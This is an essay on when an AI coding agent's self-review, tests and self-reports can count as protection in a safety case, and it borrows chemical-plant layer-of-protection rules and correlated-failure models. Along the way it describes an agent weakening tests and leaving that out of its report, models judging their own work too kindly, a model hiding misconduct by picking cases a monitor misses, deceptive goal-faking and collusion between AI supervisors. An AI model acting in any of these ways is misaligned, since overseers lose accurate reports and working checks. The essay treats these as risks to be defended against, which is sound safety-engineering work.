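# When an AI system should be allowed to help guard against its own failure modes

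## What it means to count an AI system as its own safeguard

Developers increasingly use AI systems to catch those systems' own mistakes. A model that writes software can also review the code, write tests for it and report on whether the model followed its instructions. Whether a developer may cite this help as evidence that the system is safe is a question for both AI safety and safety engineering, the older discipline that deals with aircraft, reactors and chemical plants. The answer depends on the form of help and the kind of mistake it is meant to catch.

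Suppose a customer of an online billing service notices that changing one digit in a web address brings up somebody else's invoice. The company gives the problem to a coding agent, an AI system that can read files, edit them and run programs with little supervision. The agent finds that a permission check is missing, writes a patch, and then writes six tests, all of which the patch passes. It rereads the patch and removes a leftover debugging line that would have printed customers' names into a log. Finally, it reports that it followed its instructions, which forbade it to touch the live customer database.

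Someone at the company must now decide whether the patch can go live before a person has read it. The passing tests, the review and the report all look reassuring, but they all come from the agent that wrote the patch. Suppose only a client firm's accountants may see its invoices, but the agent misread the rule and thought any employee of the firm could. The patch would then enforce the wrong rule, the tests would check for the same wrong rule, and the agent would find in its review that the two agree. The report could still be accurate, since the agent never accessed the database.

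Arrangements like this are already in use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes to its code before they are merged, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Google DeepMind (2025) described CodeMender, an agent that writes and applies security patches. In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects, including some projects as large as 4.5 million lines.

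### Safety cases

A company would have to defend its decision about the patch in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", ideally as a number. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. The evidence consists of things like test results, and the argument explains why the evidence shows that the system meets the objectives. The developer usually writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and a board or a regulator uses it to decide. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

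Safety cases spread through the energy, petrochemical and transport industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the practice of checking designs against a list of rules. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that some engineers think safety cases create false assurance, because an adequate case is hard to write and review. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. The worry about false assurance is more serious when the evidence comes from the system being judged, because a long record of clean self-reviews looks the same whether the system has no flaws or cannot detect them.

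AI developers now publish documents of roughly this kind, and outsiders have started to check them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a February 2026 Anthropic risk report on the dangers of automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to how much weight Anthropic gave to a small survey with coarse questions about how people used the model. METR judged Anthropic's next report more favorably. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

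### Failure modes and layers of protection

A failure mode is a particular way in which a system can go wrong. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe two ways that safety engineers look for failure modes. They work down from a dangerous situation, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, to the combinations of faults that could produce it, and they work up from each component's known faults to the effect on the whole system. The billing agent can write code that crashes, misread the permission rule, weaken an old test so that the patch will pass, or weaken the test and then leave that out of its report. A safeguard that catches one of these failures may not catch another.

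A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop a failure from causing harm after the failure has begun. A test that blocks an agent's bad patch is a protection layer, but better training for the agent is not, since it only makes bad patches rarer. No layer catches everything, so safety-critical industries use several, a practice engineers call defence in depth. McDermid and colleagues describe the aim as a design with no single point of failure, meaning that no one fault is enough to cause a dangerous situation.

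Stacking safeguards is attractive because their risk reductions can multiply. A safeguard's miss rate, which engineers call its probability of failure on demand, is the chance that it fails to catch a failure. Suppose the agent writes ten patches a year with a serious permission flaw. Tests with a miss rate of 0.1 let one of them through each year. If a human reviewer then checks the patches and also misses one flaw in ten, a flawed patch reaches customers about once in ten years. Each layer has a risk reduction factor of ten, meaning it divides the risk by ten, and together they divide it by a hundred.

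That multiplication is valid only if the flaws the tests miss are no harder for the reviewer to spot than other flaws. Engineers have long known that this condition can fail because of a common cause, a single event that disables several components at nearly the same time. McDermid and colleagues give floods and loss of cooling as examples, and they note that two systems built on the same software design can fail together in the same way. The agent's misreading of the invoice rule acts as a common cause because it affects the patch, the tests and the review at once.

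### Why one misreading can spread

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation. Its behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Later in training, the developer rewards outputs that people or automatic graders score highly. Once the model is in service, its weights normally stay fixed, but its context changes from one use to the next. The context is the text the model works from, including its instructions, the files it has opened and everything it has written so far in the session. An agent is a model that runs in a loop in which ordinary software carries out the commands the model writes and adds the results to its context.

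When the billing agent reviews its patch, the same weights process the same context that produced the patch. Starting a new session with the same model clears the context but keeps the weights. Using another company's model changes the weights too, although both models may have learned from much the same text. Any of these reviewers could serve as a monitor, a model or program that examines an AI system's actions and flags or blocks some of them. A simple program that refuses every command sent to the live database could also serve as a monitor.

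Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* that reward-based training discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work, because graders mark the work down when a model does so.

### Using a safeguard and crediting it

A company uses a safeguard by running it, and credits the safeguard when it claims in the safety case that the safeguard reduces the risk by some amount.

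The agent's second reading of its patch cost a few cents and removed a line that would have leaked customers' names, so the company would be foolish to turn it off. But the company has no grounds for expecting the second reading to catch a misread permission rule. For that failure mode, the safety case should assign the review a risk reduction factor of one, the same as no review at all. The review might deserve real credit for catching leftover debugging lines if somebody planted such lines in a sample of the agent's patches and counted how many it found. A safety case should therefore credit a safeguard separately for each failure mode, because it can't use a general statement that the review "works".

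The distinction matters because companies may relax other safeguards when they credit a check with reducing risk. If the billing company assumes that the agent's review cuts risk by a factor of ten, it can drop the human reviewer, or give the agent free access to the payment system, and still meet its target on paper. If that estimate was too high, the company has given up a real safeguard in exchange for protection it doesn't have. An uncredited check carries much less of this danger, though people may still grow careless because they know it is there.

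Anthropic's figures for its own reviewer show why credit must be assigned carefully. The company ran the reviewer over past changes to its code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. At face value, that is a miss rate of two thirds and a risk reduction factor of 1.5. The true factor for ordinary bugs could well be higher, since these had already slipped past whatever checks were in place at the time. But Anthropic describes them as mistakes that its engineers had made and missed, and by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged. A catch rate on human mistakes does not measure how often Claude catches its own mistakes.

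A safety case can also mention an AI safeguard without counting it as evidence of safety. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an imaginary chatbot in which an AI assistant monitors users' activity and flags suspected violations to staff. The system description includes the assistant, but the argument for safety is based on the claim that the chatbot is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tried.

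An AI system can help guard against its own failures in several ways, and the case for counting each one as a safeguard differs. In self-critique, a model reviews its own output, as the billing agent did. The developer can instead give the review to a fresh copy of the model or to a different model. In a self-report, a model states whether it followed its instructions. A model can also write checks, such as tests and filters, that ordinary software then runs without consulting any model. It can also produce evidence for the safety case by designing the evaluations, grading them or drafting the argument.

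### How much of the work AI now does

These questions mattered little while people wrote most of the code and could read the rest. At Anthropic, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of merged code before February 2025. By September 2026 its share had passed 90%, according to a securities filing that the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). At Google, AI generates 75% of new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Leading engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic said in January 2026 that AI wrote all of their code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*).

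In research, too, AI already produces some of the public evidence about how far it has taken over the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the company's research AI performs and how well the company oversees its agents. The technology site IT之家 (2026) reported the results in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and ran none of it with full autonomy. To produce these ratings, Claude studied how staff and models carried out a sample of tasks, and a separate Claude judge assigned each task a level of automation.

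After 11 weeks of study, the outside evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed some 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

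Human review has not kept pace with the number of decisions AI agents make. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, by IT之家's account, and an automated system blocked about one in 47,000 of them before they took effect. Another system reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50.

### Two intuitions

The legal maxim that no one should be a judge in their own case applies to the billing agent for the same reasons it applies to people. A judge with a stake in the result may bias the verdict, and if Greenblatt is right about training, models acquire something like a stake in having their work look good. A judge may also be sincerely wrong. Transformer cites a study in which language models tended to rate their own actions as safer and more correct than they were, which Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the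 Astera Institute, attributes more to delusion than deceit. Sincere errors are as damaging to a safety case as dishonest ones, because in both cases a bad patch gets a clean review.

On the other hand, the model may be the best-informed checker available, and sometimes the only practical one. The billing agent's context holds every file it opened and every command it ran, while a human reviewer typically sees the finished change and a short description. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown. Greenblatt has doubts about how models treat their own faults, but he told Transformer that if progress speeds up, "you don't have better options."

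Both camps could cite one of Transformer's examples. Users of the model Claude Opus 4.5 noticed glaring problems in its work that it had not flagged, but when they asked it directly, it identified the problems at once. One camp could point to the model's failure to judge its own work unprompted, and the other to its ability to find the faults when asked.

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, argues that AI systems capable and empowered enough to be of real help with safety would also be in a position to do enormous harm, so developers need a fair amount of assurance about them before they can safely accept the help. This difficulty applies to using a system's help at all, not only to counting the system as a safeguard. The concern is remote when a model writes a billing patch but pressing when it helps train its successor.

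Except in that extreme case, the two intuitions conflict less than they seem to. The legal maxim stops the accused from judging their own case, but they can still testify. Courts hear the testimony, look for corroboration and decide how much weight to give it. A developer can likewise run every check the model provides and still have to decide how much protection, if any, to credit to each one. Chemical engineers faced a simpler form of the problem when they had to decide whether a control system whose failure can start an accident may also count as a layer of protection against it.

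## When process safety lets the source of a failure count as protection

The control system at a fuel depot tracks the level in each tank, helps staff stop the flow when a tank is full, and sounds an alarm if the level gets too high. If the system fails, a tank can overflow and the alarm may fail too. Chemical engineers have rules for deciding when such an alarm still counts as a protection layer.

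*Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023), a notice from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes an overfill safeguard that should not have counted as protection. A vapour recovery unit captures the fumes that escape when tankers and ships fill up with fuel. At one site, the unit's control system failed and held the inlet and outlet valves open, so petrol ran through the unit and out of its air stack. The overfill protection failed too, because it depended on the same control system. The overheating protection and emergency shutdown also relied on it, so one fault could disable all three.

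### Layer of protection analysis

Engineers often settle such questions with layer of protection analysis, a simplified way of estimating risk that chemical companies developed in the 1990s. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) published the first textbook on it in 2001 and describes it as built on conservative rules and order-of-magnitude estimates.

The analyst picks one harmful outcome, such as an explosion after a tank overflows, and lists the initiating events that could lead to it. For each initiating event, the analyst estimates how many times a year it happens and multiplies that frequency by the miss rate of every protection layer that could stop it. Adding up the results gives the expected frequency of the accident:

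accident frequency = sum over all causes of (frequency of the cause × miss rate of layer 1 × miss rate of layer 2 × …)

The fuller equation in HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) also includes the chances of outside conditions, such as still weather that lets petrol vapour collect. The analyst then compares the total with a target. *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a training course from the consultancy Kenexis, uses targets of once in 100,000 years for an accident that kills one person and once in a million years for one that kills several. If the total exceeds the target, the plant must add or improve a layer.

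A group of regulators, companies and trade unions wrote the 2009 guidance after a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England in December 2005. The vapour exploded, and the fire engulfed 20 large tanks and burned for five days. Under the guidance, a safeguard can be included in the multiplication only if it is effective, independent and auditable.

An effective layer can stop the accident by itself and in time. It has to detect the problem, work out what to do and do it. Colin Chambers of HSE's laboratory calls this "detect – think – do". A high-level sensor with a siren is therefore only part of a layer, which also needs someone there to hear the siren and reach a working valve. Chambers notes in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (2016) that companies often claim credit for the detection alone.

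An independent layer shares no working part with the initiating event or with any other layer. An auditable layer leaves records that show it still performs as claimed. *LOPA in Action* (Bridges and Casarez, 2020) also requires such records when the layer is a person. The plant has to run drills, and operators must respond correctly and quickly enough in 90% of them to justify a miss rate of 0.1, or in 99% to justify 0.01.

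The miss rate must also cover everything that could disable the layer. A relief valve, which opens to let pressure out of a vessel, is very reliable by itself, and several companies found miss rates between 0.001 and 0.02. But maintenance crews sometimes close a second valve on the same pipe and forget to reopen it. The companies found that second valve wrongly closed 1% to 4% of the time, even where it was tagged to stay open. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) reports that the committee behind an industry handbook therefore set the miss rate for the whole arrangement at 0.1 until a site can prove a lower one.

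Finally, a layer normally counts only if it reduces risk by a factor of at least ten. Anthropic's code reviewer achieved a factor of 1.5 on past bugs, so a chemical engineer would keep running it but leave it out of the risk calculation.

### When the control system starts the accident

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, puts two limits on an ordinary control system. Under one of them, a plant may not claim that the system has a dangerous failure less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. HSE applies this limit even where a plant's own records look better, because engineers may make small changes to an ordinary control system without the scrutiny a dedicated safety system receives. IEC (2003), in its guidance on the standard, says the limit stops people from placing high confidence in systems that do not meet the standard's requirements.

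The standard also caps the risk reduction credited to an ordinary control system acting as a protection layer at a factor of ten. A layer normally needs a factor of at least ten to count, so such a system gets either the full credit or none.

The choice between the two is hardest when the control system's own failure is the initiating event. Under the strict rule, the analyst then gives no credit to any other function of that system. Some companies follow this rule as policy because the alternative takes so much work to justify.

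The relaxed rule allows credit for one other function of the failed control system. That function needs its own sensor and its own final element, the valve or pump that changes what the plant does. It normally also needs separate input and output circuits, so that the two functions share little more than the central processor. HSE also expects backup power, controls on who can change the software, and a written analysis of what could defeat both functions together.

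Ed Marszal, who runs Kenexis and sits on a committee that works on the standard, explains the rule with an industrial heater. Liquid flows through tubes inside a furnace, and if the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. Suppose the flow stops because the control system's flow loop fails. The control system may also have a function that turns the flame down when flow is low, but that function usually reads the same flow sensor, so the plant can't credit it as protection. An alarm that measures tube temperature has its own sensor, and the plant can credit it with reducing the risk by a factor of ten. If a broken pump had stopped the flow instead, the control system would not have started the accident, and the plant could credit both the flame control and the alarm.

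Marszal says the committee considered full independence too restrictive. The relaxed rule allows two functions to share a processor. He says more detailed calculations show that two functions sharing only a processor can together reach a risk reduction factor of 100, but not 1,000, because processors rarely fail. According to *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure*, industry experience puts the processor's failure rate at least two orders of magnitude below that of the sensors and final elements.

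Many control systems have a hot backup, a second controller that takes over if the first one fails. The standard does not treat the backup as independent, because the two controllers share firmware, diagnostics and the mechanism that switches between them. If the first controller's failure goes undetected, the backup never takes over.

### When an operator checks the work

HSE's guidance treats the staff who fill a tank as part of the tank's control system and applies similar rules to them. If an operator's mistake started the event, the simplest approach is to give no credit for the same operator responding to the alarm. An operator who failed to stop the flow because they were called away or misread the schedule may fail to respond to the alarm for the same reason.

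A company can claim more if a specialist in human reliability analyses how the operator would recover from that error. The specialist has to consider what would warn the operator, whether the warning would help diagnose the mistake, and how much time would remain. Bridges and colleagues extend the restriction to the operator's coworkers, so an analyst may not count the same work group, such as one shift, twice in a scenario.

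Self-checks are part of an operator's basic reliability. If an operator rereads the gauge before every important step and still gets one fill in a hundred wrong, that error rate already includes the benefit of rereading. Crediting the rereading as a separate layer of protection would count it twice. HSE treats the reminder alarms that operators set for themselves the same way. When it reviewed early analyses from fuel depots after Buncefield, it found companies double-counting the benefit of human tasks.

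An analyst can credit a check by a second person only if the check is a formal part of the procedure and the analyst can explain why the checker would see what the first person missed. HSE gives the example of an operator who has to open a valve by hand. If the operator forgets the valve, and finishing the job is the prompt to call the checker, no check takes place. If the operator opens the wrong valve, a checker who asks the operator which valve to look at will look at the wrong valve and confirm that it is open, and a checker who works from the same faulty instructions will make the same mistake. If the operator opens the right valve only partway, the analyst has to identify something the checker can see that the operator could not.

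People also behave differently when they know about a check. Operators may take less care if they expect someone to catch their errors, while checkers may be reluctant to challenge an experienced colleague. HSE sorts checks into four levels of dependency:

| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| Complete | Nobody can give a good reason why the checker would find an error that the first person missed. |
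| High | The checker can work out the right action alone, but has a common link with the first person or is likely to make the same error. |
| Moderate | The checker has a weak link to the first person, or a moderate chance of making the same error. |
| Low | The checker is sufficiently independent, and the check is designed to reveal the errors in question. |

HSE does not assign numbers to these levels. It leaves that to specialists, who have formulas for it. If an analyst is in doubt or cannot justify a figure, HSE says that "no claims should be made for risk reduction due to checking".

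### A tank overfill in numbers

Suppose a depot fills a petrol tank once a week and wants it to overflow no more than once in 1,000 years. An operator watches the gauge and stops the flow, but fails one time in a hundred. Over 52 fills a year, that gives 0.52 failures a year. The gauge also sticks about once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year.

The depot has three safeguards. The operator checks the gauge a second time near the end of each fill. The control system sounds a high-level alarm, which has its own sensor and prompts the same operator to close a separate valve. An automatic shut-off, with its own sensor, processor and valve, stops the flow if everything else fails. An optimistic analyst credits each safeguard with making an accident ten times less likely.

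| Cause of overflow | Before safeguards, per year | All three credited | Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator fails to stop the flow | 0.52 | 0.00052 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| Gauge sticks | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.00062 | 0.062 | 0.053 |

With all three credited, the tank overflows about once in 1,600 years and the depot meets its target. The tank overflows about once in 16 years under the strict rule and about once in 19 under the relaxed rule.

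The second look gets no credit in either row, because the operator's error rate already includes it and a stuck gauge shows the same wrong level twice. The alarm's credit depends on the failure mode, even though the same person answers it in both cases. It gets none when the operator caused the problem. When the gauge sticks, it gets a factor of ten under the relaxed rule, because the operator has done nothing wrong and the alarm has a separate sensor.

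The relaxed rule barely changes the total because most of it comes from the operator's errors. To meet the target, the depot could install a better shut-off with a factor of 100 and route the alarm to the pipeline company's control room, where different people can stop the flow at its source. The alarm would then count against both causes, and the total would fall to 0.00062, the figure the hopeful analyst claimed at the start.

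UK depots made a change of this kind after Buncefield. Chambers, who helped assess the sector's analyses, says that tank filling had relied on operators both to control the process and to reduce the risk. After the change, operators still did both, but an electromechanical protection layer backed them up.

### From a control system to a model

The parts of a coding agent roughly correspond to those of a control system. Its weights are like the processor, since they turn information into decisions. Its context, and the tools that bring information into it, are like the sensors. Its permissions are like the final elements, since they determine what it can change or block. IEC 61511 sets no rules for language models, but the analogy helps show what two checks have in common.

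The billing agent's review of its own patch relied on the same misreading as the patch, just as the heater function relies on the failed flow sensor. The review earns no credit as protection under either the strict or the relaxed rule.

The company could design a review that comes closer to meeting the relaxed rule. A fresh session of the same model could read the client's contract directly, without seeing the first session's notes, and look up which accounts can open which invoices. If the fresh session objects, ordinary software could block the patch, and the coding agent would have no permission to override the block. The reviewer would have its own sensors and final element and would share only the weights with the agent, but it would still earn no credit under the strict rule. A program that refuses every command sent to the live database shares none of these parts with the agent, so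 it could earn credit under either rule, though only as protection against such commands.

The agent's permissions matter for the same reason as the forgotten valve beside the relief valve. If the agent can edit the configuration file that sets which reviews run, a review's miss rate has to include the chance that the agent switches that review off, even by accident.

The rule about self-checks also applies directly to the agent's review of its own patches. If the agent reviews every patch before finishing, and the company measures how often finished patches contain a permission flaw, the measured rate already includes the effect of the review. The company can't divide that rate by a further factor to account for the review. It could compare flaw rates before and after the review, separately for each kind of flaw, which would be a simple version of the error-recovery analysis that HSE asks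 for.

HSE's question about the checker is useful here too. If the agent never noticed that a second page also displays invoices, a reviewer who sees only the changed files has no reason to open that page, as with the forgotten valve. If the agent misread the access rule, a reviewer who relies on the agent's summary of it will approve the mistake, like the checker who asked which valve to inspect. A leftover debugging line, however, is visible in the patch. The agent may have overlooked it while concentrating on something else, so it is plausible that a second reading would find it.

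An agent's errors also accumulate as an operator's do, because each task is another chance to make a mistake. If the billing company gives its agent a hundred times as much work, ten flawed patches a year become a thousand. The company would then need two more layers of protection, each reducing flaws by a factor of ten, to keep the number that reach customers the same.

### Where the analogy breaks down

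The relaxed rule works in a plant because the shared processor is the part least likely to fail. There is no reason to expect the same of a model's weights. The billing agent had the correct rule in its input but misread it, so the fault lay in the weights. If most serious mistakes arise this way, a reviewer with separate inputs but the same weights shares the part most likely to fail. A developer can't apply the plant's factor of ten to such a reviewer without measuring how often the agent and the reviewer make the same mistake.

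Plant calculations also treat many failures as random in time. Chambers gives the standard formula for the miss rate of a part that can break unnoticed, which is its failure rate multiplied by the time between tests, divided by two. A sensor that fails once in ten years and is tested every year has a miss rate of 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2, or 0.05, because a broken sensor has on average been broken for half a year when the test finds it. Testing twice as often halves the miss rate. A model's weights, however, do not wear out between tests. If the model tends to misread a certain kind of access rule, it has had that tendency since its first day in service, and repeating a test without such a rule will not reveal it.

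The frequencies are uncertain even in chemical plants, which have decades of records. Bridges and colleagues, two of whom helped to create the method, say any figure in it may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The errors may not cancel, since the same managers and maintenance crews look after every layer. Bridges and colleagues consider results below once in 10,000 years meaningless, and cite nuclear power as a warning. Licensing studies put the chance of a core meltdown at one in a million per reactor per year. The five meltdowns they describe as published, in about 9,000 reactor-years, are alone enough to make the actual rate several hundred times higher.

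Developers of AI systems have much shorter records, and a new version of a model may make different mistakes from the last. Similarly, Chambers points out that an analyst can estimate how reliable a human operator is today but can't easily establish that the operator will stay that reliable. Each change to a model's weights, instructions or tools would be a reason to measure its reliability again.

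Unlike a stuck gauge, a model may also try to hide its failure. Kenexis explains that the standard covers deliberate attacks through a separate security risk assessment, added in 2016. A check's miss rate on honest mistakes is a poor guide to how often it would miss hidden misconduct, because the model could choose the cases that the check is worst at catching. Models may also judge their own work too kindly without intending to deceive, and the closest the plant rules come to addressing that bias is HSE's remarks about checkers who trust their colleagues.

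Chambers concludes that the method is "not well suited to complex systems", because heavy dependence between failures violates its assumptions. Chambers also warns that engineers who focus on quantifying human reliability can overlook the barriers that would prevent the errors. Both criticisms apply at least as strongly to a model that writes, tests and reviews its own code.

The rules for deciding what may enter the calculation are more reliable than the calculation itself because they don't require failures to be random. In a safety case for the billing agent, the company can list each failure mode separately, trace which weights, information and permissions each check shares with the agent, and give a check no credit where nobody can explain why it would catch the error. Some useful checks will then earn no credit, and the company may pay for human reviewers it does not need. Bridges and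 colleagues report that chemical companies already tend to overestimate risk and buy unnecessary safety systems.

A company that wants to count a reviewer running on the agent's own weights as protection cannot use layer of protection analysis. Bridges and colleagues state that the method requires independent layers, and that without them the analyst must use a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures behind it. The fault tree can represent the weights as a single part whose failure defeats both the agent and the reviewer, but the analyst still has to supply the probability of that failure.

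## How much a dependent check is worth

When one session of a model reviews a patch that another session wrote, the number of flawed patches that go live depends on how often the reviewer misses flaws that the writing session has already made. That rate is usually higher than the reviewer's average miss rate but below 100%.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the risk of disaster depends on whether safety techniques fail together. Suppose a developer has ten techniques that each fail one time in ten, and a disaster happens only if all ten fail. If they fail independently, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, so that all ten fail whenever one does, the chance is one in ten, and nine of the techniques add nothing.

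Dung and Mai then consider which techniques might fail together in practice. They compare seven alignment techniques, which are ways of training or building an AI system so that it does not cause harm, against seven conditions that could defeat them. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models: rewarding outputs that people prefer, rewarding outputs that another AI system prefers, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. In Dung and Mai's judgement, the same five conditions could defeat all three:

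- The model's abilities leap ahead or far outgrow those of its supervisors.
- The model pretends to share its developers' goals.
- Further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave broadly.
- Judging an answer turns out to be no easier than producing one.
- Good behaviour learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

Feedback from an AI system adds a sixth weakness, because the system giving the feedback could collude with the model receiving it. Dung and Mai see the same risk when a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one.

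Other techniques have fewer failure modes in common. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. This could expose a deceptive model, but it fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. It is not vulnerable to collusion, but it might fail if the model became deceptive early in training. Dung and Mai think only bad generalisation from training could make both techniques fail. Two more proposals avoid most of the shared weaknesses but cost so much that companies may not adopt them, which is the seventh condition. One is Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. The other is iterated amplification, in which people split hard tasks into pieces for weaker AI systems and train a stronger system on the results. Dung and Mai's summary table shows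 iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but their text lists both as risks.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it contains no probabilities. Two techniques can share a weakness and still rarely fail together, so a safety case needs some way to estimate how often they do.

### Five levels of dependence

Human reliability specialists have had such numbers since 1983, when a handbook for nuclear plants set out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). THERP uses HSE's four levels of dependence plus a fifth, zero. Yang and Park (2026) restate its equations in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, starting from k, the checker's miss rate when the first person's failure doesn't influence the check.

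| Dependence | Miss rate after the first failure | Miss rate if k = 0.05 | Risk reduction factor if k = 0.05 | Highest possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.05 | 20 | No limit |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.098 | 10.3 | 20 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.186 | 5.4 | 7 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.525 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each formula is a weighted average of k and 1. Under low dependence, it is as if the first failure guarantees a second in one case out of 20, and the checker performs as usual in the other 19. Even a checker that never erred on its own (k = 0) would then miss one flaw in 20, and minimum miss rates like this one produce the ceilings in the last column.

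The ceilings affect which improvements are worth paying for. Under high dependence, improving the checker's own miss rate from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the risk reduction factor only from 1.9 to 2. Keeping the miss rate at 0.05 and reducing dependence from high to low raises the factor to 10.3. In a chemical plant, where a layer normally needs a factor of at least ten to count, a moderately dependent checker could never qualify. A checker with low dependence would qualify only if its own miss rate were below about 0.053.

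Yang and Park point out that the handbook documented no basis for its weights and recommended revising them when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. They tried to estimate dependence from the errors student operators made while raising a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. For a given pair of actions, they took the share of failures on the first action that were accompanied by a failure on the second, and corrected it for the failures they would expect without any dependence.

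The eight pairs in Yang and Park's preliminary results had degrees of dependence from about 20% to 100%, compared with THERP's 5% for low dependence and 50% for high. But each estimate rests on one or two joint failures and an assumed value of 0.001 for k. The results also include no pairs without a joint failure, which would have scored zero, so they are a poor guide to typical dependence. The equations show how dependence limits a check, but a developer cannot choose a level of dependence for a model's self-review by analogy with people.

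### Why failures coincide

Software engineers ran into the same problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer acts on the majority's answer. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that the programs can fail together even if the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others.

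They illustrate this with two coins. Each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another. The two conditions are equally likely, so each coin lands tails half the time. If the coins were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The true probability is half of 0.4² plus half of 0.6², or 0.26. It is higher because the condition affects both coins, even though neither coin affects the other. For programs, the condition is the input, and failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

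The gap is small for coins but can be huge for reliable software. Eckhardt and Lee imagined a population of programs that each handle about 99% of inputs correctly, with no input causing more than a tenth of them to fail. Having five programs vote would cut the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, compared with more than five if the programs failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, rather than the five needed under independence.

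Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same reasoning to a model that writes software and a checker that looks for its flaws. For a task x, let b(x) be the chance that the writer introduces a certain kind of flaw, and let t(x) be the chance that the checker misses the flaw if it is there. The escape probability, which is the chance that a task ends with an undetected flaw, is the average of b(x) × t(x) over the tasks that come up in real use:

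escape probability = E[b × t] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E is the average over tasks. The formula follows from the definition of covariance, since Cov(b, t) is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. Multiplying the two average rates, as an analyst does for independent layers, leaves out the covariance.

Suppose a quarter of the billing agent's patches involve accounts that several firms share. On those patches, the agent gets the permission rule wrong 40% of the time and the reviewer misses 40% of wrong rules. On all other patches, neither makes mistakes. Averaged over all patches, the agent's flaw rate is 0.1 and the reviewer's miss rate is 0.1, so the escape rate would be 0.01 if their errors were independent. The true rate is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.04. The difference of 0.03 is the covariance between the agent's flaw rate and the reviewer's miss rate across patches.

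The covariance is positive because patches that are hard for the agent are also hard for the reviewer. This would be true even if the reviewer were a person. Ghanem argues that shared training makes the problem worse, since a model is less likely to flag the patterns it tends to produce.

The formula also assumes that, for any given task, the writer's mistake and the checker's miss are independent. That may be reasonable when a fresh session checks the patch, but not when the agent rereads its own patch with the misreading still in its context. If the agent then missed its mistake every time, the escape rate would be 0.1, the same as with no review.

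### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment they describe in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

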